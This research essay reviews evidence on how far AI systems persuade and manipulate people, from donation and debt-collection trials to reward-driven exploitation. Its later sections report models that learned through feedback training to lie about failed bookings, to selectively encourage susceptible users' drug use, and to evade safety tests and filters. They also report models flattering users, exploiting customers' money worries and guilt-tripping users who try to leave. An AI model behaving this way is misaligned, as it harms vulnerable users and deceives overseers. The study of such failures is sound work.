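Researchers disagree about which traits to use. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found across experiments with 1,788 people that ChatGPT's messages influenced readers more when matched to their psychological profiles. That year, Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found no benefit from matching political messages to demographic facts. Teeny and Matz replied that such facts won't help if people don't consider them important to who they are, and that matching personality or moral values might work better. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed that their result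 didn't rule this out. They had tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and regarded their result as a lower bound on the benefit of matching.

Health research offers some evidence that more detailed information about a person helps to persuade them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a review of 57 studies of printed health materials, which found that tailoring the materials to readers' behaviour, attitudes and demographics helped to change what they did. A leaflet that takes account of someone's behaviour can address what is stopping them from changing it, whereas a political message written for a 45-year-old man is based on much less information about its reader.

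Many other positive results are based on ratings, which can be misleading. In experiments from *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), changing a charity chatbot's emotional language and personality affected people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently change their decisions about donating.

Experiments also need a comparison group without personalisation. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes research by Lin and colleagues in which personalisation appeared to be the most effective strategy across three experiments. A fourth experiment added a group that got no personalised answers, and found no significant difference.

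Yazan and colleagues' own experiment shows that tailoring can make an AI less persuasive. They told 407 people about an imaginary city's flood barrier and the budget that experts recommended for its risks. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts. With some participants, it said it would explain things in terms of their job, studies or hobbies, and drew analogies from these. With some, it took a warm tone and used praise and emojis.

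The plain, neutral assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts most. Tailoring and warmth each weakened the effect, and using both did no better than using neither. In every group, most people who had first approved the budget then rejected it, with no detectable difference between groups. Every version of the assistant used the same arguments, so the experiment tested whether referring to someone's background helps, not whether the assistant could use that background to find a better argument.

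### Would a longer history help?

A common explanation for the disappointing results is that the experiments gave the AI too little information about each person. Salvi and colleagues supplied six facts, while a commercial assistant may have months of conversations. They also note that AI systems can infer personal traits from posts, likes and pictures, and they expect personality and moral values to improve persuasion more than demographics do.

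The reply is fair, but the models in the *Science* experiments had more useful information than it suggests. They received each person's level of agreement with the position and the person's own explanation for it, which should be among the most useful things to know before arguing with someone. Peng and colleagues also found with their digital twins that more answers from a person don't guarantee much better predictions.

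None of these persuasion experiments gave the AI a record of how the same person had responded to it before. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested a short version of such a record. In the study, 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire, and a third had neither.

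In a five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, people's views of how competent, useful and close to them the AI was changed mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it was personalised. Personalisation did affect their attitudes to seeking advice and what they shared about themselves. If people tell a personalised assistant more, it could become more persuasive over time, but the study didn't test an assistant that was trying to change anyone's mind. It was also short compared with the months of use that worry critics.

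*MERIT* (2026) describes a design for an agent that sells insurance through customer relationships lasting several years. The agent stores a summary of each conversation, an estimate of how close the customer is to committing, a record of which strategies worked, and the concessions made in negotiation. These records are closer to a model of compliance than a list of demographic facts is, because they include how the customer responds to requests.

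Such a record would probably still take a long time to become reliable, given that the reminder agent's test of one technique on the woman took 350 evenings. If the obstacle is that the tablet makes her dizzy, the agent could find out much sooner by asking her why she skips it.

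## How far do AI agents change what people do, inside and outside experiments?

Most of the experiments in the previous section measured opinions, but an agent that models compliance needs to predict actions. A few studies have measured what people did after talking to an AI, some in paid experiments and some in the everyday work of lenders and sales teams.

### Real donations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run with the UK's AI Security Institute, covering nearly 19,000 conversations. In one, 2,888 participants each had a text conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They talked to Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 professional fundraisers, or an AI that discussed an unrelated topic. The researchers paid the fundraisers £140 an hour, and the fundraisers' firm had raised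 more than £800,000 for the charity. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

Compared with the unrelated conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. Most of Claude's lead came from larger gifts. It persuaded only 6 more people in every hundred to give than the fundraisers did, and since nobody could give more than £1, those extra donors account for at most 6 pence of the 15-pence lead.

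This is much better evidence than a survey answer about how likely someone is to donate. But £1 from a bonus is easy to give away, and the fundraisers had to type everything and could not paste prepared answers. They might do better face to face. When the researchers gave the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, they could not detect any effect of the earlier conversation, whoever it had been with.

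The conversations would also be a poor way to raise money. The study paid participants about £12 an hour, so a typical ten-minute conversation cost £2 in pay and raised 21 pence. A charity would need to find people willing to talk without pay, or to give far more than a pound.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with AI also raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. They found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated. An agent that picks the messages most likely to change someone's opinion could therefore pick the wrong ones for getting that person to act. For the donation experiment, the researchers told Claude to explain what individual gifts achieve, instead of using the fact-heavy approach that works best on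 opinions.

### A contest with champion debaters

The other three experiments in the expert study measured opinions on ten UK policy questions before and after conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the questions, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group of persuaders had qualified through a four-round persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 online workers.

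| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points out of 100) | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54% more checkable claims, but their one-point gain in persuasion could be due to chance.

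Speed seems to explain most of AI's lead. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. This fits the earlier *Science* study, in which the number of claims also predicted persuasion, although shorter, slower messages differ from long ones in more than the number of claims.

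In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. This fading matters less for a donation or a purchase, which can follow within minutes, than for a vote, which may be months away.

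### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. The researchers randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations moved people towards candidates they had not preferred, and had a larger effect than political video advertisements usually do. According to a summary of the paper, about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

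These results measure preferences and intentions, not actual votes. A voter whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 has shifted substantially but will probably still vote for someone else. Nature Asia (2025) also notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to a real campaign. Voters who know in advance that an AI will try to persuade them might argue back or not start the conversation.

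### Why an earlier review found no difference

The evidence available in 2025 gave a different picture. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between language models and people, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, that is half a point, and it could easily be due to chance.

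The search ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In seven, the model wrote a single message instead of holding a conversation. That format removes the model's main advantage over the debaters, which was making more claims, because a person with time to write 200 words can make as many as a model.

But the format can't be the whole explanation. Hölbling and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounts for the AI system, topic and format together. Its coefficients imply a difference of 0.442 − 0.236 − 0.221 = −0.015 standard deviations, essentially zero, for political conversations with Claude 3.5 or 3.7. So conversation alone did not give those models an advantage over people. The later experiments used newer models and instructions to argue with information, and either change could explain the different results. The statistical model is not very reliable,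 though, because it estimates six numbers from 12 results.

### Debt collectors and broken promises

The best field evidence comes from a Chinese online lender that uses AI and human callers to chase late payments. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers about 147,000 borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time. The company randomly assigned half of them to human callers throughout. The other half heard from an AI on days 2 to 5 after the due date, and from people after that. The table gives the money collected as a share of the overdue amount, adjusted for how long it took to arrive.

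| Collected by | AI first, then people | People throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 18% | 27% |
| Day 5 | 39% | 51% |
| Day 10 | 61% | 64% |
| Day 30 | 73% | 74% |
| Day 360 | 80% | 81% |

When people took over from the AI, they closed most of the gap within days, but never all of it. For very small debts, which the company usually left with the AI permanently, the AI was 9 percentage points behind after a month and still about 5 points behind after a year. The long-run gap was smallest for borrowers with good credit scores. Choi and colleagues suggest that these borrowers mainly needed reminding, which the AI could do adequately, while the others needed persuading.

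Both kinds of caller tried to get the borrower to promise to pay. The figures below are for the first call each borrower answered, so they don't show whether promises weakened over repeated calls.

| After the first answered call | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to pay | 44% | 65% |
| Paid that day, having promised | 34% | 54% |
| Paid that day without promising | 22% | 28% |
| Paid that day, overall | 27% | 45% |

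The AI got fewer promises than human callers did, and borrowers kept a smaller share of them. Breaking promises seems to have mattered more than not making them. If the AI had obtained promises from 65% of borrowers, as human callers did, but borrowers had still paid at the rates that followed its own calls, 0.65 × 34% + 0.35 × 22% = 30% would have paid that day. If it had obtained promises from 44%, as it actually did, but borrowers had paid at the rates that followed human calls, 0.44 × 54% + 0.56 × 28% = 39% would have paid. This division is rough, because borrowers who promise a machine may differ from those who promise a person. The AI also recorded some promises that nobody had made. A research assistant read 100 of the recorded promises and found that 84 were real.

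The comparison, if anything, favors the AI, because the AI counted only promises to pay the same day, while human callers also counted promises to pay by the end of the next day. Even so, more of the promises made to people led to a payment the same day. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine carries less moral weight. *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) compared reactions to human and AI collectors among 3,514 people in eleven European countries. According to Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors*, the calls were scripted, and people felt less judged by the AI. Feeling less judged is kinder to borrowers, but it may also be part of why they repay less when a machine calls.

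After a few days of calls from the AI, borrowers were also more likely to miss later payments. Among borrowers who had another monthly payment due, 62.7% of those first called by the AI missed it, compared with 60.4% of those called only by people. A gap of 1.3 percentage points remained at the twelfth payment. Calls at weekends and calls from inexperienced staff also brought in less money at first, but those differences disappeared within days. These human callers were still much more effective than the AI, though, so a person who collected as little as the AI might have the same lasting effect.

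An agent that learned only from the first month's repayments would miss most of this. It would see a gap of less than one percentage point and a large saving in wages, but not the payments missed in later months, which were recorded under other callers' names.

These callers were far simpler than a modern language model. They worked in 2021 and 2022, sorted each reply into one of seven categories and answered from a script in an obviously synthetic voice. A wide gap remained after five upgrades. Newer agents may hold better conversations, but people still might not feel bound by a promise to a machine. Companies are already using them. Futurism describes an AI agent that pressed a man over a $266 dispute he had already settled, and a more persuasive agent might have got him to pay twice.

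In debt collection, AI has been more successful at prediction than at conversation. *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* describes a randomised field experiment in the Netherlands in which an algorithm, instead of a collection officer, decided which borrowers to call. The algorithm achieved higher repayment rates with fewer calls.

### Telling customers that a machine is calling

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to sales calls from a chatbot or a person. When the chatbot didn't say it was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it said so at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%.

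Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it followed the same highly structured conversation as with customers who didn't know. Disclosing this later in the call reduced the negative effect, as did a customer's previous experience with AI. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019) explains that some customers were told only after they had bought something. This protects sales because customers can't use the information when deciding whether to buy.

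This looks like the opposite of Tomaino's finding that people were more persuaded when they believed they were talking to an AI. The settings could explain the difference, since Tomaino's participants had agreed to discuss a question and had nothing to buy, whereas the customers were answering an unexpected call and could end it. Attitudes to AI have also probably changed since 2019. Neither study shows what would have happened to Save the Children's donations if Claude had said it was an AI, so a charity that had to disclose its chatbot could not assume it would still raise 21 pence per person.

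### Is attention the bottleneck?

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Hackenburg and colleagues, including the persuasion researcher Ben Tappin, accept much of this. They point out that how many people see a message varies far more than how much it affects each of them, and that a 14-minute conversation is hard to reproduce without paying people to take part. An advertisement that moves a million people by one point changes more opinion in total than a chatbot that moves 10,000 people by 13.

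The cost estimates partly support the sceptics. Simon cites a study by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, which estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaigning, including the cost of reaching people. Using a language model therefore saves only about a quarter to a half, even though the software costs almost nothing to run.

The estimate may already be out of date, though. Hölbling and colleagues' review includes the same study, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of the models that showed little advantage over people. If a campaign spends $3 for each voter who finishes a conversation, and 5% of them change their vote, each changed vote costs $60. A model that is cheaper to run hardly affects this figure, but one that is twice as persuasive halves it to $30. If voters then tire of campaign chatbots and only half as many finish, the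 cost returns to $60. The difficulty of keeping voters' attention therefore reduces the value of a more persuasive model but doesn't eliminate it.

The attention argument is weakest for agents that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and nobody has to pay them to do it. The same is true of the woman with the pillbox, who installed the reminder app and looks at her phone every evening.

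Repeated conversations might also offset the fading found in the follow-ups. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 13 points, and a third of the total shift survives until the next one a month later. The shift remaining just before each new conversation would settle at 6.5 points, because (6.5 + 13)/3 = 6.5. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, and the habituation seen in HeartSteps is a reason to doubt that. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question.

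### Would anyone notice a campaign that worked?

If AI persuasion were as powerful as the experiments suggest, sceptics might expect it to have plainly decided an election or a public campaign. Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters. Hackenburg and colleagues cite several accounts of this, including a case study by a company called Convos of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. But reports that AI was used do not measure its effect, and a company's account of its own work is weak evidence.

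The lack of an obvious success is also weak evidence, unless the expected effect is large. Suppose a campaign's chatbot talks to 20,000 people in an election with a million voters, and 5% of them switch to its candidate from the opponent. Those 1,000 switches change the margin by 2,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. That could decide a very close race, but an opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points and would not detect it. A chatbot that moved most of the electorate by ten points would be hard to miss, so the lack of visible cases is evidence against persuasion on that scale.

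*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* goes further and argues that not all persuasion can be measured, because an attempt that seems to fail may still leave doubts or affect vulnerable people whom nobody tested. The follow-up surveys don't support the idea that doubts grow later, since average effects shrank. The point about vulnerable people is harder to dismiss, because if one person in a thousand were dangerously easy to influence, the expert study's 6,923 participants would include about seven of them, too few to change an average noticeably.

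Long conversations with everyday assistants hold people's attention, but most assistants are answering questions, not working for a campaign, and their effects may partly cancel out if they lean in different directions. Hackenburg and colleagues worry more about a supplier that decides which positions its model will argue for. A lean that moved each user by half a point would be tiny in any one conversation, and about as hard for an outside researcher to detect as the small benefit of personalisation in the *Science* study.

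## What happens when an agent is rewarded for getting people to comply?

A supplier can deliberately bias its model, but an agent can also come to work against its users without anyone intending it. This can happen when the agent is rewarded for how often people comply, regardless of whether complying helps them.

Suppose a pharmacy chain's agent sells vitamin subscriptions and can hold 100 conversations a day. Careful customers accept 20% of its offers, and only when a subscription suits them, so they gain 10 points from each one they accept. Anxious customers accept 60% of its offers, often for vitamins they don't need, and lose an average of 5 points per subscription.

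| 100 conversations with | Acceptances | Benefit to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Careful customers | 20 | +200 |
| Anxious customers | 60 | −300 |

If the agent earns a point per acceptance, its best policy is to talk only to anxious customers. The harm to them doesn't appear in its reward, so it would follow this policy without any goal of harming them. Natarajan and colleagues, by contrast, had to instruct their adversarial robot to minimise the team's score.

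The agent also gains from making people easier to persuade. Suppose it can spend one conversation alarming a careful customer about their health. It sells nothing that day, but the customer then responds like an anxious one. Over ten conversations, the agent can expect 10 × 0.2 = 2 acceptances if it never alarms the customer, and 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 if it alarms them first. An agent that considered only the next reply would never do this. Planning further ahead stopped the reminder agent from nagging, but it makes this agent more harmful because the reward is wrong.

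Rewarding uplift, the increase in compliance caused by asking, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose asking raises subscriptions from 15 to 20 in 100 among careful customers and from 5 to 60 in 100 among anxious ones. The uplift is 5 points for the careful group and 55 for the anxious group. Asking an anxious customer now brings the agent eleven times the expected reward of asking a careful one, up from three times when compliance was rewarded. Counting acceptances is harmless only when everyone who accepts benefits, as with a prompt to wash one's hands. It is a bad basis for reward when the people who are easiest to persuade benefit least.

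### A model that learned whom to exploit

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would learn such a policy. The models were rewarded for good user ratings rather than for compliance, but the incentive is similar because a model can get more reward by influencing the person who rates it.

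They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, they trained the model to produce more conversations like those with especially good ratings and fewer like those with especially bad ones. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the tool for booking tickets failed, and users gave bad ratings when the model told them about the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had worked. In another, users described a temptation such as drug use and gave good ratings when the model encouraged them, so it learned to do that.

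Few real users would reward that kind of encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the drug-use setting and others like it with only 2% of users susceptible. The model learned to encourage the 2% and give everyone else appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently can earn more good ratings than treating everyone the same. Suppose, for simplicity, that susceptible users like only encouragement and the rest like only sound advice. Among 100 users, encouraging everyone would earn 2 good ratings, giving everyone sound advice would earn 98, and giving each group what it likes would earn 100.

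The model told users apart by cues in their backgrounds and messages. At first, the descriptions of susceptible users included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which may have made them too easy to identify, but the result held without those hints.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards, the first of which was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model safer than it was. The tests were a poor check anyway, since training with a group of users of whom 2% were susceptible left the scores no worse than before. The test questions presumably lacked the cues that set off the behaviour.

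The second safeguard used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about the error and started talking users out of their trips, which the filter was worse at spotting. In the conversations about drugs and other temptations, the filter caught most of the openly harmful replies, but borderline ones got through, and the model still learned from them to encourage users to give in.

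When Williams and colleagues let the model write private notes before replying, the notes almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. Someone checking the notes for stated bad intentions would usually have found concern for the user instead, whether or not the notes reflect how the model reached its answer.

The experiment's main weakness is that it involved no real people. It shows what training does if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many such users exist. The larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour, so the result is not limited to one small model.

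### What has happened since

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably amplified this behaviour. The company made several other changes at the same time, so the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

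Some expert testers felt that the behaviour of an updated GPT‑4o was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, because automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The training had rewarded the same kind of approval that those users gave, so their approval was a weak check on whether the training had gone wrong. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

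*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a similar conclusion about ratings from another chatbot team, which built models to predict whether a user would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, so a chatbot trained directly on those predictions could learn to flatter. The team now uses the predictions only as additional scores for ranking possible replies.

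Rewarding models for sales or popularity has also made them less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), models competed for the approval of simulated audiences in three tasks, including selling products and attracting attention on social media. Small gains in performance came with sharp increases in deception and disinformation.

A model may exploit a customer even if it was never rewarded for getting people to comply. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant in 540 everyday scenarios. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended on its own, then instructed it to steer the customer towards the other. In one scenario, an airline customer who was short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to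 promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish exploitation from ordinary sales talk, which argues from the merits of the option. A reply counts as exploitation only if it takes something the customer has disclosed and uses it as a reason or as pressure. To measure targeting, they compared replies to customers who mentioned a difficulty with replies to customers who said the opposite, and subtracted any difference found when the model had no goal. The table gives the results for the nine open models. In the last row, the models were also promised 100 points for each success and instructed to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared.

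| Instructions | Replies that push the company's option | Extra exploitation of distress | Extra exploitation of money worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal | 14% | – | – |
| Goal | 54% | 6.7 points | 10.4 points |
| Goal, points and attention to the customer's fears | 69% | 11.6 points | 15.8 points |

The last row changes two things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the points. Of the 15 models, 14 pushed the company's option, and 12 used distress or money worries to do it. But the models exploited customers who said they knew little about the subject slightly less than those who said they knew it well.

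GPT-6.1-sol was the exception, pushing the company's option in about 2% of replies or fewer, whatever its instructions. Developers can therefore build models that largely resist such goals. But Jiang and colleagues studied single replies in invented scenarios and did not test whether customers would follow the advice.

### Do people follow an adviser with a hidden goal?

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested AI advisers with 233 people. Participants considered either financial choices, such as which product to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three advisers. The first was neutral and tried to help, the second had a hidden goal of steering participants to a harmful option,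 and the third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

| Switched to a harmful option | Neutral adviser | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial choices | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional choices | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives the first two financial figures as 35.8% and 62.3%. Jiang and colleagues summarise a 2026 journal version of the study, in which a hidden goal raised the odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold. An increase in odds is proportionally larger than the increase in the share of people. In the emotional choices above, for example, the odds rose about fivefold, but the share of people who switched rose only 3.3-fold.

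The list of tactics made no clear difference, so a company wouldn't need expertise in psychology to get this effect. A satisfaction survey wouldn't reveal it either. Among people making financial choices, 87% of those whose adviser had a hidden goal but not the list called it helpful, compared with 98% of those with a neutral adviser.

Some of the gap comes from the neutral adviser's good advice, which moved people to the best option in 32% of financial cases, compared with about 5% for the manipulative advisers. Sabour and colleagues had no group that decided without an adviser, so the gap can't be used to measure the harm from manipulation alone. The choices were also hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their own money.

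### Using manipulative tactics and succeeding with them

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments at Google DeepMind, which measured how often a model used manipulative tactics separately from how well it influenced people. The researchers recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India to consider a public policy, a financial investment or a health supplement. Some read one-sided information cards, while others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of arguing for one side. The researchers either instructed the model to use manipulative tactics or gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

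The researchers counted eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency, but only in the policy conversations. There, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of the tactics when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a goal.

This difference in tactics often had no detectable effect on the outcome. On policy, both versions changed people's minds more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. In finance, where the model was most effective, the instruction to manipulate helped strengthen views that people already leaned towards, but it didn't significantly affect how many switched sides or were willing to stake part of a small bonus on their choice. In health, where the model was least effective overall, only the version told to manipulate got more people to switch sides than the cards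 did.

Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged a group or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

A reward for compliance reinforces whatever works, whether or not it looks manipulative. If appeals to guilt put people off, training would tend to remove those appeals, and a count of manipulative tactics would fall while the agent became more influential. A tactic that works on only a few people can also look ineffective on average, and the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to use such a tactic.

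Akbulut and colleagues couldn't ethically expose people to serious harm, so they invented the funds and supplements. Results in India differed from those in the UK and US on most measures, so findings from one country may not hold in another.

### When the user tries to leave

Companion apps offer AI characters as friends or partners, and many earn more the longer people stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model chat briefly with six of these apps and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used some form of emotional pressure, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or would hurt the character by going. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used emotional pressure.

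The audit doesn't show where this behaviour came from. Training on engagement or a company's instructions could have produced it. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which may have been designed to be possessive.

An experiment with 1,161 adults showed that such replies keep people in the conversation longer. Each person talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. After a neutral goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. When the chatbot hinted that it had something more to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. A needy reply, which said that the chatbot existed only for the user, kept them for 42 seconds.

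Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, while anger led people to send more messages after all five manipulative replies, often to object. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, and neither did guilt, although several of the replies seemed designed to cause it. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they wanted to leave. An agent that counted those messages as engagement would be treating attempts to leave as success.

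The risk of losing customers may discourage some of these replies but not others. De Freitas and colleagues showed the same replies to another 1,137 people and asked them to rate, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 for a neutral goodbye, 70 for the needy reply and 43 for the hint. So an agent that learned from both time spent and cancellations would probably drop the needy reply and keep the hint, which held people longest and provoked no detectable backlash. However, the study tested only single goodbyes, and the hint may stop working once users learn that nothing interesting follows.

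### Wanting more and liking it less

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) worked with the UK's AI Security Institute to study repeated chatbot use. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make versions ranging from cold and formal to "relationship-seeking", meaning that the chatbot expressed emotion, talked about itself and showed interest in the user as a friend would. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version for short conversations every weekday for four weeks.

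In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people grew more attached as the weeks passed. They became sadder about conversations ending, slightly more so with the relationship-seeking versions, which also made them keener to seek AI companionship in future. After a month, these versions had produced no detectable benefit to emotional or social health.

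Kirk and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by whether they came to want the AI more or less, and to like it more or less. About 23% came to want it more while liking it less, which the researchers consider a sign of dependence. That percentage alone is weak evidence, because about 25% would have landed in this group if wanting and liking had both changed at random. The comparison between versions of the AI is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern.

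Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most engaging and created the most attachment, while the most intense version put people off. An agent that adjusted its warmth to maximise engagement or attachment would therefore settle near a moderate level, where its behaviour might not seem extreme. The typical model released in 2025 was already close to that level.

In a talk on this research, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) warned that training on short-term preferences may select features that later harm users. Rewarding ratings from the twentieth session instead of the first would remove much of the advantage of relationship-seeking. Rewarding how often people come back could make things worse, because wanting grew over the month and people can return every day to something that does them no good. The effect of OpenAI's plan to give more weight to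 the long term therefore depends on what the company measures.

### Doesn't ordinary marketing do the same?

Salespeople on commission also earn more from customers who give in easily, and good ones notice when a customer is worried and adapt. Advertisers test messages and keep those that sell. Jiang and colleagues cite a survey of 11,000 shopping websites, which found that 11% used designs meant to steer or trick customers. The incentive is old, and an AI that only writes better advertisements doesn't change it much.

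A system that estimates how each person will respond, acts on the estimate and learns from the result can gain from tactics that would fail if used on everyone. An advertiser who sends everyone the same message has some reason to avoid tactics that most people dislike. Suppose a tactic makes 2% of people 30 percentage points more likely to buy and everyone else 5 points less likely. Using it on everyone changes the share of people who buy by 0.02 × 30 − 0.98 × 5 = −4.3 points, so the advertiser drops it. An agent that can recognise the 2% uses it only on them and raises the share by 0.6 points, so the majority's dislike no longer protects the minority from the tactic.

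A salesperson can do this too, but learns from a limited number of customers and may feel sorry for them. An agent can pool what it learns from millions of conversations and use it in all of them at once. People may also tell an assistant more than they would tell a salesperson, because they describe their debts or fears to get help. But GPT-6.1-sol resisted its instructions more consistently than a sales team under pressure probably would, so replacing people with AI could also protect customers.

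The model in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned from many users what a susceptible person sounds like, then recognised others within a single conversation. Sceptics can also point out that personal data has added little to AI persuasion so far, and that learning how one individual responds can take hundreds of attempts. These points apply less to this model, because it didn't need a long history with anyone.

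This also makes the behaviour harder to catch than a misleading advertisement, which anyone can read. If an agent exploits 2% of its users, an inspector who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of finding no exploitation. An inspector who poses as a confident, well-informed customer may never encounter it.

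## When does using a model of a person become manipulation?

An agent that picks out the 2% of users who are easiest to exploit is plainly manipulating them, but most uses of a compliance estimate are harder to judge. Here are four things the reminder agent could do with its estimate for the woman with the pillbox:

- It waits until she has finished a phone call before reminding her to take the tablet.
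- It answers her stated worry about dizziness by suggesting that she ask her pharmacist.
- The app's maker wants her to share her pillbox records with her daughter. She usually refuses in the morning, so the agent asks at eleven at night, when she is tired and refuses less.
- To get the same permission, the agent first asks her to enter her daughter's name, then to send her a weekly greeting, and only then to share the records.

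If each of these raises the probability of compliance from 0.3 to 0.6, and the benefits and drawbacks of asking are the same in each case, a planner will score all four equally. The designer needs another way to tell them apart, and philosophers have offered several.

### Influence that people can't see

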